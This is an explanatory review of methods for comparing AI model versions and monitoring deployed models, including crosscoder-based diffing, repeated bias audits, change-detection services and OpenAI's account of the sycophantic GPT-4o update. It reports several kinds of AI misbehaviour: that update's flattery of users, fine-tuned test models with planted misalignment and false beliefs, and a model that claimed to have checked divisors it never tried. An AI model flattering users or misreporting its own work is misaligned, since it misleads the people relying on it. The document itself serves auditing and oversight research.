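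Some evidence comes from models that were not built to test these methods. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Diff Mining listed "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" among the top tokens. This is correct, but anyone who read one of the model's answers would have noticed it. Anthropic also used amplification in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as reported in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025).

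Averaging activations dilutes rare changes, and using more realistic test models would not fix this. Suppose an update changes a refund model's activations only when an order is more than 30 days old. If one text in 1,000 mentions such an order, the average contains only a thousandth of the change. As with written answers, choosing better texts helps only if someone already suspects old orders. An investigator without a specific suspicion needs a method that separates different changes, such as a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for both models.

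## Comparing two models feature by feature

In a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary of features for two models. If an update made a refund model both stricter about old orders and more apologetic, a crosscoder could in principle represent each change with a separate feature.

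Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes an activation from each. From the pair it computes a single list of feature strengths, *f*. It then rebuilds each activation from that list, using a separate direction *d* for each feature in each model:

$$\hat a^A=b^A+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat a^B=b^B+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B$$

On any given text, a feature for apologies therefore has one strength for both models, but it can point in a different direction in each and contribute more to one than to the other. Training minimises

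$$\|a^A-\hat a^A\|^2+\|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\bigl(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\bigr)$$

The squared terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing each activation. The sum after λ is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features inactive. For each feature, it adds the feature's strength multiplied by the combined length, or norm, of its two directions.

After training, the lengths indicate which model a feature belongs to. The relative decoder norm is model A's share of the total length:

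$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

If the apology feature has length 1 in both models, the ratio is 1/2 = 0.5 and the feature is shared. If it has length 9 in model A and 1 in model B, the ratio is 9/10 = 0.9 and the feature is nearly exclusive to A. To find what an update added, one would look for features nearly exclusive to the updated model.

### Shared features that looked new

The early results of this method were misleading. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They used a slightly different ratio (0.94 for lengths 9 and 1) and found that the features fell neatly into base-only, shared and chat-only groups, but relatively few of the 3,176 chat-only features had a recognisable meaning. The sparsity penalty had produced false chat-only features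 in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose the chat model's activation contains 1.5 units of a concept and the base model's contains 0.4, and that λ and the feature's strength are both 1. For the base model, leaving the concept out adds an error of 0.4² = 0.16, while including all of it adds a penalty of 0.4. Leaving it out gives the lowest loss, so training shrinks the base direction to 0. For the chat model, a length of 1 minimises the loss. The relative decoder norm is then 1, even though the base model also contains the concept and a fair ratio would be 1.5/1.9 = 0.79.

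The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept into separate features for the two models. A shared feature with strength 1 and length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that do the same job have a combined penalty of (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. The loss is the same for both solutions, so training may produce the split one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind that pointed in exactly the same direction.

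To expose false chat-only features, they measured how much of each one the base model's activations contain. For each model *m*, the test finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits the activations, then divides the base model's β by the chat model's:

$$\beta^m=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\bigl\|\beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-a^m(x)\bigr\|^2,\qquad \nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

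A feature that only the chat model has should give a ν near 0, and one equally present in both should give about 1. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.4/1.5 = 0.27, so the base model has the concept as well. Repeating the test on parts of the activation shows which artefact is responsible. After shrinkage, the concept appears in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. Decoupling leaves it in the rebuilt part, because other features have supplied it.

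Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. Replication alone would not have revealed the problem, because a second crosscoder trained with the same loss is prone to the same artefacts. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced the core results on the same two Gemma models. Minder and colleagues also found similar effects in crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently.

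### Limiting the number of features instead

To fix this, they dropped the penalty and limited the number of active features directly. A rule called BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. Length no longer adds to the loss, so shrinking a useful direction no longer reduces it. Splitting a concept also counts as two active features towards the limit instead of one. With this rule, fewer features looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of those that did really were.

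Minder and colleagues then tested how much the features affected the chat model's predictions. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the candidate features with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap between the predictions from the base activation alone and the chat model's own predictions. Adding the other half closed 6%. With the original loss, the high-ratio half did no better than the other half.

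The features were also easier to interpret. One responded far more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?", and another responded when the user stated something false. Several corresponded to different reasons for refusing. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which suggests that much of what chat training adds happens there.

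Even the improved crosscoder captured only part of the difference between the models. All its features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer but 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. The crosscoder also can't show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active.

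### Subtracting before learning the dictionary

A simpler design, the difference autoencoder, is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Anything that is the same in both models cancels out, so the whole dictionary is available to represent what changed. In early tests on the Gemma pair, difference autoencoders accounted for more of the difference between the models' predictions than a crosscoder did.

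Subtraction loses the starting value, though. A concept that rose from 0.4 to 1.5 looks the same as one that rose from 0 to 1.1, although only the second is new to the model. The method also requires the numbers in the two models' activations to correspond one to one. A model and its fine-tuned version meet this condition, but unrelated models generally don't, and their activations may differ in length.

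### Reserving features for each model

Crosscoders can compare unrelated models, but they are biased towards shared features. A shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary and helps reconstruct both models' activations, while an exclusive feature helps reconstruct only one model's. The exclusive features that do emerge can be hard to use. In preliminary work, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that these features tend to be active on many texts and to mix several concepts.

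Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has 131,072 features. In the main version, 6,554 of these (5%) belong only to model A, another 6,554 only to model B, and the other 90% are shared. With these sets written as *I*, and leaving out the constants, the loss is

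$$\Bigl\|a^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^A\Bigr\|^2+\Bigl\|a^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^B\Bigr\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives features that have stopped being active, and BatchTopK limits how many are active at once.

Every feature in A's section has a decoder vector of length 0 in model B, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 1. This ratio is therefore not evidence that the feature is exclusive to A. A concept that both models have would also get a ratio of 1 if training placed it in A's section, so exclusivity needs a separate test.

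Unrelated models also split text into different tokens. One might encode "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The software lengthens the stretch of tokens from each model until both stretches cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each stretch. This worked for about 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

Anthropic, whose fellows programme ran the project, compares the method to a programmer's diff tool, which lets someone review 50 changed lines instead of a million, and to a bilingual dictionary with extra sections for words that exist in only one of the languages. The diff analogy makes the method sound more reliable than it is. A diff tool lists exactly the lines that changed, while a crosscoder learns an approximate list that can omit real differences, include false ones and vary from one training run to the next.

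### Checking whether exclusive features are exclusive

Jiralerspong and Bricken first measured these errors on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They made up 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. They consider this the most likely situation with real models.

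It also usually produced more false positives. Some were concepts that both models share but that ended up in a section reserved for one model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety auditor can discard a false lead later but can't follow up a difference that never appears on the list. This is reasonable as long as someone has time to check the leads.

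For real models, they devised an exclusivity score:

1. Train a direct linear translation between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder.
2. Translate the feature's direction from its own model into the other.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have an LLM judge rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

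A score of 5 means that the two effects had nothing in common. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, a score of 5 was more common among the reserved features than among the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, and a score of 1 was much less common. Shared features scored nearly the same in both designs.

A bad translation can give a feature the same score as a missing counterpart. One Llama feature, for floating islands, scored 5 because its translated version made Qwen write repetitively about "the user". Qwen can presumably represent floating islands in some other way. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy and claim only that an exclusive feature has no linear counterpart in the other model, not that the other model lacks the concept.

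### Four open models compared

They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table shows the main features they confirmed by steering in both directions.

| Model | Feature | When strengthened | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Writes propaganda | Answers more truthfully about Tiananmen Square, which it normally refuses to discuss |
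| Llama | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS | Copyright refusal | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it |
| DeepSeek | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Writes propaganda | Stops censoring |

On 30 prompts for each of the Qwen and Llama features, steering strongly affected the model that had the feature and barely affected the other. A standard crosscoder trained on the same pair found only one broad, less exclusive version of the party-alignment feature and no feature for American exceptionalism.

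Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political features because of earlier research on topics that models refuse to discuss. They had not expected the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can reveal an unsuspected difference, although asking both models for song lyrics might also have revealed it. The second party-alignment feature is a weaker replication than it looks, because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen's model.

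To test how stable the findings were, the researchers trained five crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, varying the random starting point and the size of the reserved sections. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as those about the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference. If each run has an independent 80% chance of finding a feature, a second run lowers the chance of missing it from 20% to 4%.

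In March 2026, Anthropic suggested that this kind of comparison might have caught the flattery that appeared in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

### Finding small changes from fine-tuning

Comparing a model with its own update may be harder for this design. In preliminary tests, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder had trouble when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, developed a version for this case. A rare change contributes so little to the total reconstruction error that training can ignore it at almost no cost. They therefore added a term for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two activations:

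$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Bigl\|(a^{\text{ft}}-a^{\text{base}})-\sum_{i\notin I_S}f_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}})\Bigr\|^2$$

Only features outside the shared section contribute to this prediction, so the design in effect puts a difference autoencoder inside a crosscoder. Some of the training text was the two models' own answers to ordinary prompts, because these are more likely than web text to reveal what fine-tuning changed.

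The tests used ten models with the same kinds of planted behaviour used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six with emergent misalignment, two with false beliefs, one that played the guessing game and one that preferred cats. For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three features with the most extreme ratios. They counted the behaviour as found if, for at least one feature, both the effect of steering and the texts that most activated the feature matched the behaviour.

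Delta-Crosscoder found all ten behaviours. A crosscoder with a designated shared section found six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found four or five (the paper's total for one version doesn't match its list). However, the standard for success was loose. The cat model counted as a success even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

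Delta-Crosscoder did not clearly improve on the Lens, a much simpler method. A language model tried to infer the purpose of each model's fine-tuning from five texts and two steered answers alone. Its grades were similar to the Lens's best published grades for misalignment and false beliefs, lower for the cats, and perfect for the guessing game, where the Lens's were also perfect. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues did not rerun the Lens, and its published grades came from an agent that could question the fine-tuned model. Delta-Crosscoder needs no such agent, but it has to train on about 200 million tokens, far more text than the Lens uses.

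Kassem and colleagues also measured the noise floor by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy, and the ratios all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. In one test with a real fine-tuned model, the most extreme ratio was only about 0.525 (printed as 52.5). A feature can therefore matter without being close to exclusive to one model, and an auditor who looked only at ratios above 0.9 would have missed this one.

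### From a list of features to an explanation

The two reserved sections of a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder hold about 13,000 candidates, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features identified as exclusive to one model do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. To narrow the list, they had Claude Opus 4.1 label each feature from the ten texts that activated it most and flag any that might relate to harm, such as censorship, prejudice or deception. Labelling took about 500,000 queries for each experiment. The published features are therefore examples whose selection depended on how the flagging prompt described harm. A feature for refusing refunds on old orders, for instance, would probably be labelled accurately but not examined further.

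The labels are only partly reliable. To test a label, the researchers gave it to an LLM judge along with 20 texts, half of which strongly activated the feature, and asked the judge to pick the texts that matched. The judge was right 88% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This tests whether a label describes when a feature is active, not what the feature does. For example, one GPT-OSS feature had a label about OpenAI in general, but strengthening the feature made the model say that it was ChatGPT.

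Steering tests what a feature can do, but strengthening a feature gives only weak evidence that the model normally relies on it. A strong enough push may produce behaviour that the model would never show by itself, just as activation patching can activate dormant pathways. Suppression is a better test of normal use. Suppressing one feature in Qwen changed its answers about Tiananmen Square, which suggests that the feature contributes to the usual refusal. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature in Llama had no clear effect, so there is little evidence that the model's ordinary answers depend on it. Strengthening the misalignment features from Delta-Crosscoder readily made base models misbehave, but suppressing them only partly corrected the fine-tuned models.

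In these experiments, suppressing a feature meant subtracting a fixed amount of its direction at every token, even where the feature was inactive. Suppression could therefore push the model towards something new as well as removing the feature's effect.

None of these tests shows where a feature came from. Anthropic notes that the behaviours could reflect deliberate training decisions or have emerged unintentionally from the data. Comparing models from different developers, such as Llama and Qwen, can't settle this. Comparing versions of one model from before and after each stage of training, as some developers do before a release, could narrow it down, but outsiders seldom have the intermediate versions.

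## Observing deployed models over time

A shop that rents an AI agent to handle refunds often can't run last year's version of the model, but it can send the same test requests every month, save the answers and compare them. Researchers study commercial models over time in much the same way, and the saved answers are often their only record of the earlier model.

### The prime-number test

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while OpenAI still offered both. One test asked whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version of GPT-4 correctly classified 97.6% of 500 numbers and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

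However, all 500 numbers were prime. On this test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, even if neither can tell primes from other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. In one written answer, the March GPT-4 listed all the divisors it needed to try, then said that none of them worked, without having tried any.

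Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy on the revised version fell from 84% to 51% by June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

The March figure is too high for a model that nearly always guesses "prime". The choice of composites probably explains this. The revised test included numbers such as 16,450 and 9,175, which the March version correctly rejected because they are divisible by 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every composite with a factor below 30, so the last digit could not be used to identify composites. Their conclusion that all the models were equally bad at the task therefore holds for hard composites, but the March GPT-4 could identify easy ones.

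### Changed behaviour and changed ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that a model gets its abilities from its long initial training, which developers don't repeat, and that cheap and frequent fine-tuning changes how it responds. On this view, a model's behaviour can change a great deal between versions while its abilities stay much the same.

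For example, in the 2023 study's coding test, the researchers gave the models 50 easy programming problems and submitted the answers, unedited, to a website that runs code. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the submissions invalid. When the researchers submitted only the code, the earlier version solved 52% of the problems and the June version solved 70%.

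A changed habit can disrupt a customer as much as a lost ability. If a shop's payment software expects its AI agent to reply "40" and the agent starts replying "€40", refunds stop. A new prompt can correct the habit, but it can't restore a lost ability. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that GPT-4 needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability.

A test that uses one fixed prompt can't show whether a model has lost an ability or only changed how it responds to that prompt. If a reworded prompt restores the old score, the model still has the ability. If several rewordings fail, either the model has lost the ability or the tester hasn't found the right prompt.

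### An audit repeated after a year

New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit result still describes the model a year later.

Each model played an investor. It read a startup pitch with the founder's name and university, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Thirty-six names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. The universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, plus a lower-ranked one in each country (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per pitch.

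| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The audit took 248,400 calls over 13 months. By the second date, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and the platform that hosted DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, which refers to a dated version. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain any change in GPT-4.1's answers.

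Facchini measures the advantage of an elite education with Cohen's *d*:

$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{elite}}-\bar x_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here *x̄* is the average investment in each group, counting a refusal as zero, and *s* is the standard deviation of the amounts. For GPT-4.1, *d* fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year, and the gap fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Founders with French names had an advantage over those with white American names in 2025 (*d* = 0.30), but this advantage had disappeared by 2026. The penalties for British and Chinese universities also shrank.

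Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two dates (*p* = 0.005). Calls about the same name are not independent evidence about founders in general, so the stricter test treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the units. On that test, no single effect changed significantly after correction for testing nine effects. The audit therefore shows that GPT-4.1's overall pattern of bias changed, but it doesn't firmly establish that the elite premium shrank.

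### The same bias in the successors

Facchini also compared each original model with the successor its provider offered in September 2026. The elite premium was positive in every model, but its size depends on the measure used.

| Provider | Gap, original | Gap, successor | *d*, original | *d*, successor | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 | None |
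| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 | One year |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 | One year |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 | One year |

Mistral's gap in euros fell while its *d* more than doubled, because the new model's amounts were much less spread out. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled, but its *d* hardly changed. In every pair, the nine effects taken together differed between the two models. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change was significant after correction for all the comparisons.

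DeepSeek's bias had also shifted from how much money founders got to whether they got any. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the elite founders' advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have recorded an improvement.

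The main weakness of these comparisons is that three of the four successors were tested a year after the originals. Providers can change how they run a model during a year, so the difference combines the effect of the new model with whatever else changed. OpenAI's successor, for example, differs by €12,021 from GPT-4.1's result on the same day, but by only €8,037, a third less, from GPT-4.1's 2025 result. Nobody can retest the other three originals for a same-day comparison, because they are no longer available in the same form.

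The study has other weaknesses. The 2025 responses were saved without a record of which model produced them, so the identification of GPT-4.1 relies on the saved test code. Settings also varied between models. For example, OpenAI's successor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran with its reasoning turned off, while Google's successor model always reasons before it answers. Facchini also developed the theory behind the study after seeing the first two rounds of data. The theory is that a bias belongs to a whole class of models, while an audit result goes out of date.

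The October round tested whether the premium depended on the pitch. Six models judged six kinds of startup, and the premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Within each of the other five models, the premium varied between pitches by a factor of up to 2.7. An auditor who used a new pitch each year could easily mistake the effect of the pitch for a change in the model.

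### How much an unchanged model varies

The 2023 study measured the noise floor for an opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. The March and June versions gave different opinions on 27% of questions, so most of that 27% was a real difference between the versions.

Facchini used the October round in the same way. GPT-4.1's elite premium moved from 0.37 to 0.38 in five weeks, so the change of 0.10 over the previous year was about ten times as large. For female founders, the change over the year was no larger than the change over five weeks, so it could easily be noise. But a single repeat gives only a rough estimate of the noise. If the elite premium had moved by 0.03 in those five weeks, the year's change would have been only about three times as large.

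The noise floor also differs between models, so an auditor can't use a floor measured on one model to judge another. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's premium changed in a year. Facchini can't say whether this was a real change or noise. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini treats this as instability rather than a change over time.

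*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether services that resell access to well-known models secretly substitute cheaper ones. It uses obscure factual questions, chosen because the official model tends to answer them the same way each time, whether rightly or wrongly. Even so, the four official models tested repeated their earlier answers only 84–93% of the time, and the method uses a model's own variation to decide when to raise an alarm.

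Suppose the official model gives a different answer to 10 of 100 questions when the auditor asks again. Its true rate of variation could be higher than 10%, so the method uses the 99% upper confidence bound, which is about 19%. It then flags a reseller only if the number of different answers would be unlikely at that rate. Here the threshold is 27 out of 100, so a reseller with 20 different answers would pass.

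In tests with this cautious threshold, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense. They raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, or in 30 more under varied settings. On six commercial platforms, they flagged 7 of 28 services as inconsistent with the advertised model.

### Monitoring a service continuously

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built Stability Monitor, which checks a service every few hours. It needs only ordinary customer access and works in five steps:

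1. Send a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 requests in all, and collect answers of a few tokens.
2. Convert each answer into a vector, called an embedding.
3. For each prompt, compute the energy distance between the new answers and a saved baseline, and add up the distances.
4. Use a permutation test to find how often chance alone would produce a total that large.
5. Combine the evidence from successive checks. If it passes a set threshold, record a change and make the latest answers the new baseline.

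The energy distance is

$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

where *X* and *X′* are two old answers, *Y* and *Y′* are two new ones, and 𝔼 means the average over such pairs. The formula takes the typical distance between old and new answers and subtracts the typical distances within each set. A model whose answers always vary widely therefore doesn't get a high score for that reason alone.

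For example, suppose each answer were a single number, with old answers 1, 2 and 3 and new answers 4, 5 and 6. The average distance between the sets is 3, and the average distance within each is 4/3. The energy distance is 2 × 3 − 4/3 − 4/3 = 3.33.

The permutation test randomly divides all six answers into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to do this, and only two of them, the original division and its mirror image, give a distance as large as 3.33. The *p*-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1. Even a complete separation is weak evidence with three answers in each group, so the method needs hundreds of answers.

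If the monitor ran eight times a day and raised an alarm whenever *p* fell below 0.05, it would raise a false alarm about every two and a half days, even if the service were stable. Leshin and colleagues therefore use e-values, a measure of evidence designed to accumulate over repeated tests. Each check uses the same baseline until the monitor records a change, so it can also detect a series of small shifts that add up.

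They tested the monitor on a server they controlled, changing one thing at a time:

| What changed | Example | Checks until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision of the weights | 16 bits to 8 bits | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The monitor recorded exactly one change in each case. This is good evidence that it is sensitive, but weaker evidence about false alarms in practice, because a private server is probably steadier than a commercial one with many users.

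Leshin and colleagues then monitored several companies that offered the same open model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, they found no change in the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer. At another company, DeepInfra, they detected a change at nearly every check. A list of change dates isn't much use for a service this unstable, because the monitor can't distinguish a deliberate update from constant variation in how the company runs the model.

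Better-chosen prompts can also make the monitor cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, and reads only the first token of each answer. Suppose an update raises one of two tied logits by 0.1. At a temperature of 0.05, this shifts the odds from even to about 7 to 1. If one token had already been well ahead, the same update would have had no visible effect. The method performed about as well as ones that need more access, and cost a thirtieth as much as the best alternative with ordinary access. Its tests covered 131 commercial services. Leshin and colleagues note that the tied prompts have to be found separately for each service, and perhaps again after each change.

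### Changing only the precision

Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) tested open models such as Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B at several levels of precision. Training and prompts stayed the same, so any difference larger than the noise floor must come from compression.

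The compressed models did well on standard safety tests, refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and choosing the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. But about a quarter of their answers to open questions contained stereotypes, in all eight languages tested. One of these questions was about student and middle-aged tenants who were behind on their rent.

The evidence supports the claim that a compressed model can pass short safety tests and still give biased answers to open questions. It doesn't show that compression caused the stereotypes, because the rate stayed between about 24% and 27% at every level of compression and Ferrara's article gives no rate for the uncompressed models. Ferrara also says that whether more compression makes a model more biased depends on which LLM judge does the scoring.

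Stability Monitor detected compression immediately, but it measures how much the answers changed rather than whether the change matters. A harmless change in wording could trigger the same alarm as a new bias.

### Choosing the models to compare with

An auditor with no earlier answers on file can compare a service with other current models instead. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, do this to look for rules that one company has built into its model, such as avoiding topics that might embarrass the company. They put the same questions to *K* models and compute how far each model's answer is from the others:

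$$\delta(q_i,M_j)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\text{cos-dist}\bigl(e_i^{(j)},e_i^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here *e* is the embedding of a model's answer to question *q*, and cos-dist measures the difference in direction between two embeddings. The model's deviation score is the average over all questions.

The score depends heavily on the other models. Suppose a refusal and a full answer are 0.6 apart, while two refusals, or two full answers, are 0.1 apart. With the same full answer to a sensitive question, a model scores 0.6 if both of the others refuse, 0.35 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore choose models from different companies and treat them as a reference rather than as a standard of correct behaviour.

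Facchini detected the elite premium by comparing each model's outputs for different founders. The premium appeared in models from five providers, so comparing those models with one another could show only that some had a larger premium than others.

### Finding the date but not the cause

Regular tests can show that a service changed between two dates. Those dates were a year apart for GPT-4.1 and can be hours apart with Stability Monitor. The answers alone don't show why the service changed, because new weights, a new safety filter, different hardware or different settings could all have the same effect. An outsider who had sent GPT-4o the same questions every day in April 2025 could have dated the update that made it flatter users, but could not have found what in its training caused the change.

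Sometimes the company serving the model can explain a change. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, another company that offered Kimi-K2. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Facchini looked for such explanations in the public documents of six companies. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the same model's output, but no such change is documented as happening between the GPT-4.1 tests. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog on its website, but the model's responses did not reveal it.

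Facchini proposes that every response should state which version of the model produced it. This would expose a redirect like Google's, but not every change. Claude Fable 5.1's responses carried the same label in September and October, although its elite premium had risen. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that similar behaviour doesn't establish that two models have the same weights, so matching answers can't rule out a change either.

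Outsiders can test a suspected cause by rerunning the old version, but they may soon lose access to it. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice although its policy for such models is six months.

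## Case reports from developers who compared model versions

Companies that train models keep the earlier versions, know what changed in training and can look inside each version, so they can investigate causes that outsiders can't. They can also use what they find to decide whether to release a model. Their case reports cover real products or large models that few others can study. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and a comparison that found nothing is less likely to appear. The reports also lack a control group of similar releases for which the developer skipped the comparison, and outsiders usually can't repeat the work because they don't have the models.

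### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through review.

Most of OpenAI's evidence favoured the update. It generally scored well on standard sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy.

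The only warning came from the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch, some of whom said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

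The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had added the same kind of votes as a reward in training. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them and also do well in the A/B test.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of the review. The company first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which quotes it. Three days later, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes, including the new use of votes, changes to memory and fresher data. It said that each had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

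OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without one or more of the changes. With three changes, a full test would take eight versions, one for each combination. Without such a test, nobody outside the company can tell which changes mattered, or whether it took all three to cause the problem.

Anthropic's suggestion that model diffing might have caught the problem is also untested, and Anthropic offered no comparison of the two GPT-4o versions to support it. Even if a diff had listed a feature for flattery, someone would have had to pick it out from thousands of others and give it more weight than the good A/B results. OpenAI had already received one warning and launched anyway. It has since said it will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

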